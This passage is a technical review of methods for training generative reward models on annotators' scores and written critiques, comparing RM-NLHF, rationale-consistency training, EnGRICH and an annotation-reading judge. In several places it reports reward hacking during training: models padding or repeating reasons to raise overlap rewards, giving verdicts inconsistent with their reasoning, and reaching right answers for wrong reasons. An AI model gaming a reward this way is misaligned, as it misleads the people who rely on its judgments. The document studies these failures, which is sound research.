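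Despite the paper's title, Luo and colleagues used scores to prepare for training. For the first stage, they picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, which required knowing which answers were right. They used GPT-5-nano's scores to build the pool of favourable critiques. They also had to remove critiques that praised concise answers, because these made the policy's answers shorter and shorter.

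Training on critiques also optimises a score implicitly. Luo and colleagues show that asking the model for a response that would receive critique $c$ ideally gives the same result as maximising the reward $\log p(c \mid x, y)$, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the example above, the clear and accurate summary has a reward of −0.2 and each of the others −2.3. The wrong year and the muddled prose lower the reward equally because annotators overlook them equally often. The reward therefore weights each fault by how often annotators mention it, even if they consider one fault much worse than the other.

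There is little evidence yet that training on human critiques of writing works. Mathematics problems have right answers, so a critique that correctly identifies a wrong answer gives most of the information a score would. A good test on summaries would change only the form of the feedback. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) has a suitable design. Its comparison policies go through the same training steps but learn from a model that predicts a single reward instead of producing language labels.

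### When the deciding reason is missing

All of these methods can go wrong if the annotator doesn't write down what mattered most to her. Recall the annotator who gave a summary a 2 for being far too long but wrote only "Accurate and easy to follow." Without the 2, the record looks like praise:

| Method | What the policy may learn from this record |
|---|---|
| Sentiment regression | Accuracy and readability are valuable. The pragmatic learner also lowers the value of brevity, because nobody mentioned it. |
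| Rewards for marked phrases | The praised phrases are good, and the padding costs nothing. |
| Revision | There is nothing to fix, so the long summary may become the training target. |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Summaries that are far too long receive this kind of praise. |

The pragmatic learner's mistake shows that what a learner should infer from silence depends on why people stay silent. In Sumers and colleagues' game, teachers were trying to tell the learner which shapes to collect, so the learner could reasonably assume that unmentioned shapes weren't worth much. But an annotator may stay silent because the form allows only one sentence, because she didn't realise what had influenced her, or because she expects her rating to convey the rest. Lowering the value of unmentioned features could therefore do harm when learning from annotators, even if it helped in the game.

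Some forms also make omissions certain. Scheurer and colleagues asked for only the most important shortcoming, which suits a single revision but leaves the other faults unrecorded. Even when annotators are asked to record every fault, they miss some, as Kocmi and colleagues found in a test with planted errors.

If only some annotators omit the reason, a large dataset still carries a weaker signal. Suppose annotators write "Accurate and easy to follow" for 80% of summaries of the right length but only 40% of overlong ones, because half the annotators who would otherwise write it complain about the length instead. Asking the feedback-conditional policy for this critique then doubles the odds of a summary of the right length. Asking for "Accurate, easy to follow and the right length" should work better, because annotators would rarely write that about an overlong summary. But this requires the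 developer to know that length matters and the policy to have been trained on enough critiques that mention it. If nobody writes about length, both kinds of summary get the same critiques and the policy can't learn to prefer either.

The rating of 2 is the only sign in this record that the critique left something out. So even a developer who plans to train on critiques should keep the ratings and first compare them with the scores the critiques imply. If a rating is much lower than its critique implies, the developer can ask the annotator what else was wrong, or leave the record out. Wang and colleagues instead train on both, rewarding a model for matching people's reasons as well as their verdicts. A record like the merger summary, in which the annotator named the faults but didn't consider them serious, is much safer to train on, provided the developer uses the critique to correct the summary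 and not to infer a lower score.

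## Training on both the score and the critique

A generative reward model can learn from both the score and the critique because it writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. Three methods from 2026 use the annotator's preference label to grade the verdict and the annotator's critique to grade the reasons. Their results are mixed, and when the label and the critique contradict each other, all three can reward the model for giving reasons that contradict its verdict.

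### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

An outcome reward also reinforces lucky guesses. Suppose a model can tell which response is better in half of all pairs and guesses in the rest. It will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Guessing would almost never work on a maths problem with thousands of possible answers.

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues measured this as part of their work on a method they call RM-NLHF. Several models judged pairs from the validation set of HelpSteer3-Preference. For each correct verdict, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the main reasons in the model's critique with the reasons that human annotators had given. The last column below shows how often the two had too little in common:

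| Model | Correct verdicts | Lucky share, if every error was a failed guess | Correct verdicts with reasons unlike the human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 22% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 24% | 33.6% |
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 65.0% | 54% | 44.2% |

The third column is a rough prediction that assumes all of a model's errors are failed guesses, in which case about as many of its guesses must have succeeded. The measured shares are close enough to the prediction that guessing could explain much of the problem, but not all of it. Claude's share is well above the prediction, perhaps because some of its reasons were good but the annotators hadn't mentioned them. Gemini was also grading its own critiques, which may have made its results look better.

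### Counting shared reasons

A month later, a separate team, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), published a finer measure in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into atomic reasons, drop vague remarks and merge duplicates, which left about four reasons per pair. Nineteen language models then judged the pairs, and each listed its five most important reasons.

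Another model scored how well each human reason $i$ matched each listed reason $j$, with $s_{ij}$ running from 0 for no match to 1 for a full one. Rationale consistency for a pair of responses is the best total that one-to-one matching can achieve, divided by the number of human reasons $|H|$:

$$RC = \frac{1}{|H|} \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

Here $\pi$ is a matching that uses each reason at most once. Without that restriction, a model could cover four human reasons with one broad remark.

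Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini agreed with the human labels about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Both models correctly preferred the second of two sets. o3 gave three of the annotators' four reasons, including that the first set broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini gave none of the four, citing instead the second set's emoji and the heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, and it didn't check the first set's length.

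Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that hides its aims. Nothing in these results suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything, and anyone could read its poor reasons.

The measure seems stable. Scores from two grading models were almost perfectly correlated ($R^2 = 0.98$), and the ranking of models stayed similar on 207 creative-writing pairs with other annotators (rank correlation of 0.85).

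### Three ways to reward reasons

All three methods use reinforcement learning to make a critique more likely when its reward is above the average for critiques of the same pair.

Suppose the annotator prefers the second merger summary, the clumsy one, and lists three reasons in the critique: "The first gives the wrong year, leaves out the job losses and never names the buyer."

**RM-NLHF** adds a bonus for sharing enough of them. A language model, GPT-5-mini, picks out the core reasons in both critiques, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own. Two reasons match only if they make the same point about the same response. If the human gave $h$ core reasons, the model gave $g$, and $t$ of them match, the overlap is

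$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{h+g}$$

This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's reasons that match) and recall (the share of the human reasons that it found). The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 \le 0.5 \\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Output in the wrong format gets −1.

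**Rationale-consistency training** multiplies instead of adding. The model lists its reasons in order of importance, and the reward is

$$R = v \times \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_k P_k\, m_k$$

Here $v$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. The sum is average precision, a standard measure from search engines that is higher when the matching reasons come first.

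**EnGRICH**, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, doesn't compare critiques with each other directly. It trains one model to write a short rubric for each pair, containing up to five points that a good critique should make, and a second model to check critiques against it. The rubric writer learns from human critiques but doesn't see them when it works, so it can also write rubrics for pairs that have none. If a critique covers $m$ points correctly, misses $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, its score is

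$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

and the reward for a right verdict is $1 + \lambda q$. A wrong verdict gets 0, as in RM-NLHF.

The table applies the three rules to four critiques of the merger summaries. It uses $\lambda = 0.5$, which was EnGRICH's setting, and assumes that EnGRICH's rubric contains the annotator's three reasons:

| Model's reasons, in order | Verdict | RM-NLHF | Rationale consistency | EnGRICH |
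|---|---|---|---|---|
| First has the wrong year; first omits the job losses; second is shorter | Second | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Second is shorter; first has the wrong year; first omits the job losses | Second | 1.5 | 0.39 | 1.4 |
| Second is shorter; second is friendlier; second has a better title | Second | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First has the wrong year; first omits the job losses; first never names the buyer | First | 0 | 0 | 0 |

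The methods differ most on the third critique, which reaches the right verdict for reasons the annotator never gave. RM-NLHF gives it exactly the group's average reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. EnGRICH encourages it slightly, while Rationale consistency discourages it as strongly as a wrong verdict. This is harsh when the annotator's critique is incomplete, because a good reason she didn't write down gets no reward.

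None of them rewards the fourth critique. This is called gating, and the teams had practical reasons for it. Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always came with bad critiques, so there was little to reward. Without the gate, their model's critiques stopped improving late in training.

The rules also treat padding differently. An extra reason lowers RM-NLHF's precision. Under EnGRICH, a claim unrelated to the rubric doesn't lower the score, even if it is false. Such a claim doesn't lower average precision either if it comes at the end of the list. EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of the other methods, so its model doesn't seem to have padded them much.

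The grader still has to judge how serious a wrong year is. RM-NLHF instructs it to count only the fatal error when the human critique identifies one, such as a critical factual mistake. If GPT-5-mini considers the wrong year fatal, the human critique has one core reason instead of three. The overlap for the first critique in the table then falls from 0.67 to 0.5, and that critique loses its bonus. The annotator's view of how serious the error is can affect this only if she wrote it down.

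### What happened in training

Wang and colleagues had human critiques for about 36,000 of their 164,000 training pairs. For the rest, they trained a scalar model called MetaRM to predict the reward that comparing a critique with a human one would have produced. They kept updating MetaRM during training because the critiques it scored kept changing.

Over seven benchmarks, the full method averages 0.634, compared with 0.616 for verdict-only training, a gain of 1.9 points. The published seven-benchmark average for the full method is 0.648, which would be a gain of 3.2 points, but that figure covers only the first six benchmarks. The full method improved on every benchmark. The correction also shrinks the apparent benefit of gating, since the version without gating scored 0.628.

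The critiques changed more than the scores did. On the same validation set, the model trained with RM-NLHF used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only model. Words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer. The method also made each training step of the 7-billion-parameter model 26% slower, which seems acceptable if the new critiques are better.

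Rationale-consistency training produced larger gains. Wang and colleagues trained two models with and without the reward for reasons, keeping everything else the same:

| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% | 80.3% |
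| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% | 84.6% |

Verdict-only training also made the reasons worse, lowering rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. Training with the combined reward instead raised it from 0.25 to 0.37. On creative writing, a subject outside the training data, verdict-only training lowered consistency from 0.24 to 0.17, while the combined reward prevented this decline but barely improved consistency, to 0.25.

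With verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other also rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, the share was 0.05%. The method of extracting human reasons probably explains part of that drop. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only problems and errors, so the human lists contained little praise for the model's praise to match.

#### A less favourable comparison

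Li and colleagues then tested both earlier methods against their own. They used 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques, and averaged the results over seven benchmarks:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
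| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Both earlier methods roughly tied with verdict-only training or did slightly worse. The comparison is unfair to rationale consistency, which needs a human critique for every pair and so could train on only a fifth of the data. Matching a model trained on all of it is not a bad result.

That explanation doesn't apply to RM-NLHF, since its MetaRM covered the other 48,000 pairs. But Li and colleagues used much less data and different base models, which answered without reasoning at length first. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. After the correction to its average, RM-NLHF's gain in its own tests was under two points, so a gain of 0.3 on one model and a loss of 0.2 on another are less surprising than they first seem.

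Imitating critiques was the worst way to use them. It lowered the smaller model's average and raised the larger one's by less than verdict-only training did. This agrees with the results for the justification model in HelpSteer2-Preference. Imitation used only the 12,000 pairs with critiques, so it may have done worse partly because it had less data.

EnGRICH's advantage doesn't come only from grading reasons. When all eight critiques of a pair reach the wrong verdict, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. EnGRICH then shows the model one of its failed critiques, together with the rubric and a list of what the critique missed, and lets it try again. If the new verdict is right, it replaces the failed attempt. A much larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, also prepared the rubrics and labels from which EnGRICH's graders first learned. On Gemma3-12B, Li and colleagues removed one component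 at a time:

| Version | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 70.3 |
| Without second attempts | 69.3 |
| Without a reward for reasons | 68.2 |
| Without second attempts or a reward for reasons on pairs that lack human critiques | 67.4 |
| With a rubric writer that stops learning after its initial training | 66.7 |

Rewarding the reasons adds about two points here. But when a rubric writer that had stopped learning graded the reasons, the average was 66.7, compared with 67.4 for verdict-only training, so grading reasons poorly can be worse than not grading them.

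#### Grading only some of the data

When a developer has few critiques, adding the bonus only where they exist can work less well than using an outcome reward alone for every pair. In one RM-NLHF experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model human critiques for half of its training pairs and graded only its verdicts on the other half. It did worse than a model trained on verdicts alone for all the pairs. Using MetaRM on the second half raised the average from 0.535 to 0.555 for one base model and from 0.617 to 0.636 for another.

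EnGRICH's results support the same conclusion, though less strongly. When it graded reasons only on the fifth of the data with human critiques, its average was 67.4, the same as for verdict-only training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting reward signals but didn't test that explanation. A few thousand critiques seem to help little in this kind of training unless the developer can extend them to the other pairs.

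#### Effects on the policy

A better reward model should train a better policy, and each team reports that its model does. In direct comparisons, policies trained with RM-NLHF's reward model beat policies trained with a verdict-only reward model 52% of the time and lost 39% of the time, and their answers were shorter. Rationale-consistency training raised a policy's creative-writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%. Its gain on harder general prompts, from 19.1% to 21.2%, was small enough to be due to chance.

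In Li and colleagues' comparison, policies trained with either of the two earlier methods scored within 0.6 points of the verdict-only policy on all three benchmarks, while the EnGRICH policy beat the verdict-only policy by 2.2 to 3.3 points. The earlier methods again looked less effective in an independent test than in their developers' own tests, but the team that ran the independent test has a competing method.

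### Overlap with one person is not correctness

All these rewards are based on the assumption that a critique is good if it resembles what people wrote. A model could find a real error that the annotator missed and get no reward for it, or repeat the annotator's mistake and get a bonus. Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their score measures quality only relative to the rubric and the labels that the checking model assigns.

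Human critiques also vary too much to serve as a complete list of good reasons. In Kocmi and colleagues' translation study, annotators who repeated the task marked only about 30% of the same text. If annotators' reasons vary as much when they compare chatbot answers, a rationale consistency of 0.4 might be close to what a second person would score. We can't tell whether 0.4 is poor without a human score on the same test.

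Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that overlap with a human critique is still a useful stand-in for correctness. They judged by hand whether 49 model critiques were correct, then tried several ways of predicting their judgments. GPT-5-mini matched their judgments 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was correct, and 86% of the time when it measured the overlap in core reasons with the human critique. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73% and 92%.

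This check is weaker than it looks. With 49 items, the true figure behind the 86% could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, was right only 27% of the time when asked directly, far worse than a coin toss. This suggests that most of the critiques were bad and that the model approved nearly all of them. If so, a grader that rejected every critique would have scored about 73%. The same records also included the human critiques, so the researchers may have favoured them when deciding what was correct.

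Another way to test the reasons is to act on them. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro edit a small model's answers, making only the changes a critique specified. With RM-NLHF's critiques, 87.2% of the edited programs passed their tests, compared with 82.3% for critiques from the verdict-only model. Code tests don't depend on anyone's opinion, so this is better evidence than overlap. The model trained with RM-NLHF chose the two answers to edit in both cases, so the difference comes from the critiques. But its critiques added little to good selection alone, since 86.0% of its picks passed when it chose the best of eight programs with no editing.

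Models can also exploit a reward for overlap. When Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall alone, the model listed more and more reasons, which made it more likely to match the human ones. After they switched to $F_1$, it eventually began repeating the same reason, so they had to tell the grader to give repetitive critiques a score of 0.

The objection applies most strongly when a model's reason matches none of the annotator's. A developer can reduce the problem by pooling reasons from several annotators, as the rationale-consistency work does, so that a model gets credit for a point if any annotator made it. A fact-checker could then compare each reason that still doesn't match with the response and penalise only the false ones. The model that noticed an extra error in the merger summary would then not be penalised for it.

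### When the label and the critique contradict each other

Recall the annotator who marked the first merger summary as better but wrote a critique that favoured the second. The published rules imply the following rewards:

| Verdict | Model's reasons | RM-NLHF | Rationale consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The first is better written | 1 | 0 |
| First | The second has the right year and mentions the job losses | 1.5 | 1 |
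| Second | The second has the right year and mentions the job losses | 0 | 0 |

The highest reward goes to a model that picks the first summary while giving reasons for the second. Gating causes this because it rewards the reasons only if the verdict matches the label, and the reasons must then match a critique that argues the other way. A coherent critique that agrees with what the annotator wrote gets no reward. Rationale consistency is the more extreme of the two, since it rewards only the incoherent critique.

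This is a deduction from the rules and not an experimental result. None of the three papers tests such records, and neither does PrivacyAlign.

One of RM-NLHF's own illustrations has this form. It shows two messages to a friend who has lost his job. The model picks the second for its "upbeat energy", but the human critique contains only criticism of the second. Wang and colleagues present the model's verdict as correct, so the label must contradict the critique. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it shows how easily a contradiction can go unnoticed when nobody compares the label with the critique.

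The damage depends on how common contradictions are, which nobody has measured for HelpSteer3-Preference. A handful among thousands of consistent records would probably make little difference. A larger number could teach the model that its verdict needn't follow from its reasons. Models can evidently learn this, since when Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts inconsistent with its reasoning.

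Differences over severity are easier to handle. If an annotator prefers the first summary for its clarity but admits that it has the wrong year, RM-NLHF rewards a model for making both points and still choosing the first, so nobody has to turn her critique into a number. Rationale-consistency training may lose this advantage because its extraction step keeps only problems. It would reduce "Clear and well organised, but it gives the wrong year and leaves out the job losses" to two faults in the summary she preferred. Unless she also wrote down the second summary's faults, the extracted list would appear to contradict her preference, even though her full critique did not.

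EnGRICH is less exposed to a contradictory critique, because the rubric writer produces the rubric without reading it, but more exposed to a wrong label. If the rubric correctly lists the wrong year as a fault in the first summary but the label wrongly marks that summary as better, the highest reward again goes to a model that picks the first summary and lists its faults. This can happen even on pairs that have no human critique. Second attempts could make the problem worse. If all eight critiques sensibly favor the second summary, EnGRICH treats them as failures, and training reinforces only a new attempt that switches to the first.

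A developer should therefore check the data for contradictions before using any of these rewards. Removing a contradictory record is probably safer than keeping its label and switching off the reward for reasons, given what happened when RM-NLHF graded reasons on only part of the data. As a second safeguard, another model could read each critique generated during training, without its verdict, and infer which response it favours. The reward for reasons would apply only if that inference matched the verdict. In the table above, this would remove the bonus from the incoherent critique. The rationale-consistency rule would then reward none of the three critiques, which is better than rewarding the wrong one.

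### A judge that reads the annotations

In their PrivacyAlign experiments, Tamber and colleagues have a language model judge new drafts using everything the annotators said about a scenario, instead of applying a fixed rule for combining labels and critiques. The model's prompt contains the agent's task, the two original drafts, and each annotator's preference, leak and omission marks, and explanation. Its instructions are to treat all this as guidance, because annotators may disagree or miss things.

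During training, the policy writes four new drafts for a scenario. The judge compares every pair in both orders, on a scale from −2 to 2, and a draft's reward is its average margin over the other three. Drafts less than half as long as the originals lose up to 4 points, since an almost empty message would leak nothing. The judge is a frozen copy of the model the policy started from, so the policy can't be learning from a stronger model.

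The alternative was a generative reward model that had learned from the annotators' preferences and leak marks and judged new drafts without seeing any annotations. On the test scenarios' original drafts, it matched the human preference 77% to 83% of the time, compared with 43% to 52% before training. Tamber and colleagues then trained three small policies with each kind of reward. A clean draft neither leaks sensitive information nor omits anything relevant:

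| Policy and reward | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 63.0% | 49.4% | 18.9% |
| Model trained on labels | 35.1% | 60.1% | 25.8% |
| Judge that reads annotations | 40.8% | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Model trained on labels | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| Judge that reads annotations | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
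| Model trained on labels | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that reads annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The judge that reads annotations produced the most clean drafts for all three policies. Its 1.5-point lead on Qwen3-4B could be due to chance because there were only 200 test scenarios, but it led by 9 to 11 points on every policy when the prompt stressed privacy.

These results don't show that the written explanations made the difference. Tamber and colleagues didn't train the model on omission marks because they considered them too rare, and its policies did worst on omissions. On leaks, which it was trained on, it beat the judge for two of the three policies. It also had to apply general lessons to each scenario, while the judge was given human annotations of that scenario. The evaluation may also favour the judge, because the two models that marked the test drafts were given human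 annotations too. A fair test would give the judge the same annotations with and without the explanations.

The study offers a cleaner test of the annotations as a whole. When the untrained model judged without the annotations, the policy got worse. With the annotations in its prompt, the same model was the best source of reward in the study. Annotations also helped stronger judges. Tamber and colleagues asked four recent models to judge the 60 drafts that the researchers had labelled themselves. When the models could read the annotations of the other draft in each pair, their average agreement with the researchers' labels rose from a kappa of 0.45 to 0.54 for leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 for omissions.

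This approach could also handle contradictions better. When an annotator's preference favours one draft and the explanation favours the other, the judge can detect the conflict and rely on other annotators or on the drafts themselves. RM-NLHF and rationale-consistency training can't do this, because they grade the judge's verdict against the preference and its reasons separately against the explanation. It is unknown whether a small model would detect these conflicts in practice, but a developer could test this by swapping the labels on some records and measuring how much the judge's preferences change.

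The judge's main drawback is that it needs annotations for every training prompt. PrivacyAlign has 1,150 training scenarios, and a developer who adds a new one must first pay people to annotate it. A trained reward model can score prompts that nobody has annotated. Reading the annotations looks like the better choice for a small set of difficult prompts where people often disagree about what matters, but annotating the hundreds of thousands of prompts used to train a general chatbot would be expensive.

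## Testing what the reward model has learned

Developers usually compare reward models by how often they agree with human labels not used in training. This measure treats every label as correct, so a model that learned from critiques loses points where the critiques and labels conflict.

Suppose a developer holds out 1,000 pairs of responses, and in 100 of them the annotator's critique favours the response she rejected. One reward model learned from labels and another from critiques, and both are right on 80% of the other 900 pairs. In the 100 conflicts, the first picks the labelled response 80% of the time and the second picks the critique's favourite 80% of the time, whichever of them is really better. If careful adjudication would side with the critique in 70 of the conflicts, the ranking of the two models reverses:

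| | Learned from labels | Learned from critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by the original labels | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy by adjudication | 75.8% | 78.2% |

If adjudication sided with the label in 70 conflicts instead, the first model really would be better, but by 2.4 points and not 6.

### What accuracy misses when labels are wrong

Accuracy can also stay high after serious damage to the training data. Wu, whose experiment on swapped choices found that annotators rarely notice them, also swapped labels on purpose to see what reward models would learn. The data were 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Wu reversed a random share of the labels, trained Bradley-Terry reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The smaller model, which was right about two-thirds of the time with no swaps,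 changed as follows:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of labels swapped, about 6% of the test pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Because accuracy reflects only the difference between the two, a developer looking only at accuracy would think almost nothing had changed. Some of these pairs, though, would probably have changed order in any new training run.

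The average reward margin, which is the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, fell much faster. It halved with 16% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. This sounds worse than it is. If people prefer response A with probability $p$, and a random share $s$ of labels is reversed, the labels favour A with probability

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

and the Bradley-Terry gap that fits them is $\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$. With $p = 0.8$, the gap is 1.39 for clean labels, 1.05 with 10% swapped and 0.49 with 30% swapped. It reaches zero only at 50%, so until then a model with enough data would still rank A first. Random errors make a reward model less confident before they make it wrong. The lost confidence can still matter, because a weaker reward has less influence against a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

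Other experiments fit this pattern. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model still scored 75.7% on RewardBench after random labels had replaced half of the originals. About half of those random labels would match the originals by chance, so this is like swapping a quarter of the labels. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Bradley-Terry model fell to chance when half of its labels were swapped, while the paper's own generative model held up much better. Labels contain no information when half of them are swapped, so the generative model's remaining accuracy must have come from something else, such as its earlier training.

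Wu also checked whether the damage would affect a policy's output. A chatbot wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the response it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unswapped labels scored the picks. The clean model's picks scored 0.335 higher than a random response, though this figure is inflated because the model was grading its own choices. Picks by the model trained with half the labels swapped scored about the same as a random response, as expected from a model trained on noise. The more useful finding is that every corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses. The highest of 64 numbers will usually beat the highest of 4, whatever the numbers measure, so a rising reward doesn't show that the responses are getting better.

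#### Whether conflicts are close calls

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly, so Wu also swapped 30% of labels selected by reward margin. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins changed the order of 23% of test pairs, little more than random swaps did. Swapping those with the smallest margins changed 40%, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random. So if scores and critiques conflict mostly in close calls, and the score is often the one that's wrong, a small number of conflicts could do a lot of harm.

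The result is surprising, though, because reversing the label on two nearly equal responses should do little to mislead a model. Wu suggests that close calls supply most of the training signal, and the Bradley-Terry loss does produce larger gradients on pairs that the model has not yet separated. But the gradients are larger still on a clear pair with the wrong label. Both model sizes showed the effect, but it needs repeating on other data before anyone relies on it. A small margin may also mean only that the reward model can't tell the responses apart, even when people easily could.

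Nobody has shown that conflicts between scores and critiques cluster in close calls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes more disagreement on ambiguous prompts, and Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and rankings pointed in opposite directions more often when the ratings were close. Neither study compared an annotator's score with her own critique. Conflicts may also occur when one response is clearly better. The conflict in the merger summary comes from a large merit and a large fault, and such a response might clearly beat or clearly lose to its rival.

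To check, a developer can sort pairs by how far apart other annotators rated the two responses, then compare the conflict rate in the closest third with the rate in the furthest third. The annotator's own strength of preference is unsuitable for sorting because a slip can change both that strength and whether the record counts as a conflict.

### A test on adjudicated conflicts

The methods for handling conflicts should be compared on conflicts. No published study of AI feedback seems to have done this, but the procedure is simple:

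1. Before training, set aside a random sample of conflicting records, and keep any other records with the same prompts out of the training data.
2. Mix in some ordinary records and give them all to fresh experts, who see the prompt, the responses and the guidelines but neither the score nor the critique.
3. Train one reward model per method on the remaining data, from the same starting model. Repeat each run a few times, since individual runs vary.
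4. Compare the models with the experts' verdicts, separately for conflicting and ordinary records.

The experts need help finding errors, because even specialists miss many when they work alone. Showing them the critique would help, but it would also bias the test in favour of models trained on critiques. A developer can instead have human or AI fact-checkers list possible errors in both responses, then give the experts that list without saying whether the annotator noticed any of them.

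Always believing the label and always believing the critique are two simple baselines. When the critique favours the response that the label rejects, exactly one of them is right, so the two baselines' accuracies add up to 100%. If the experts side with the label in 70% of conflicts, a reward model that scores 60% has done worse than always believing the label. Ties should be counted separately, and so should disputes of taste, where the experts may have different preferences from the annotators.

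#### How many conflicts the test needs

Suppose one method is right on 60% of conflicts and another on 50%. The number of records needed depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. If that share is $d$ and the difference in accuracy is $\delta$, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

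records. Here $\delta$ is 0.1:

| Conflicts that only one model gets right | Adjudicated conflicts needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 240 |
| 50% | 390 |
| 70% | 550 |

The middle row applies if the two models' mistakes are unrelated. A model trained on labels and one trained on critiques will tend to choose opposite responses for these records, so the last row may be more realistic.

Finding 390 conflicts takes a fairly large dataset. In the earlier example of a conflict detector, 1,000 records yielded 120 flags, of which 75 were real conflicts. At that rate, a test requires 5,200 records and more than 600 flags for people to check. The 390 conflicts also exclude those the detector missed, which may be of a different kind. If 10% of the experts' verdicts are wrong, independently of the models' errors, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8, and the test needs about 610 conflicts instead of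 390. A test with 50 conflicts could reveal a severe failure but would rarely show which of two reasonable methods is better.

For ratings, the developer can compare each model's squared error against the adjudicated rating. Adjudication accounts for most of the cost, and the developer can reuse the same records to test every later model as long as they are kept out of training.

### Whether better reasons predict better policies

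A reward model that judges fixed responses well can still train a bad policy. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests of mathematics, code and conversation, however, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse after its early gains.

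Their explanation is that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for bad reasons. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the reasons behind each correct verdict with a reference explanation. On pairs from HelpSteer3, RRM-32B missed the decisive point in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of its correct verdicts with poor reasons to 47%.

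Lai and colleagues then defined a fidelity score, the share of all pairs in which both the verdict and the reasons are right, and correlated it with the average quality of the policies that seven reward models had trained. The second row below repeats the calculation from their published scores without RRM-32B:

| Correlation with policy quality, over three benchmarks | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
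|---|---|---|
| All seven reward models | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Without RRM-32B | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.92 |

Fidelity predicts policy quality better on all three benchmarks either way, but most of the striking gap comes from one failed policy.

Changing how reward models are trained gives better evidence. Lai and colleagues trained reward models with a reward that required both a correct verdict and acceptable reasons. Policies trained with these models averaged 59.7 and 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 for policies whose reward models had learned from verdicts alone. These results support the idea that reasons matter, as do the more mixed policy results for RM-NLHF and EnGRICH.

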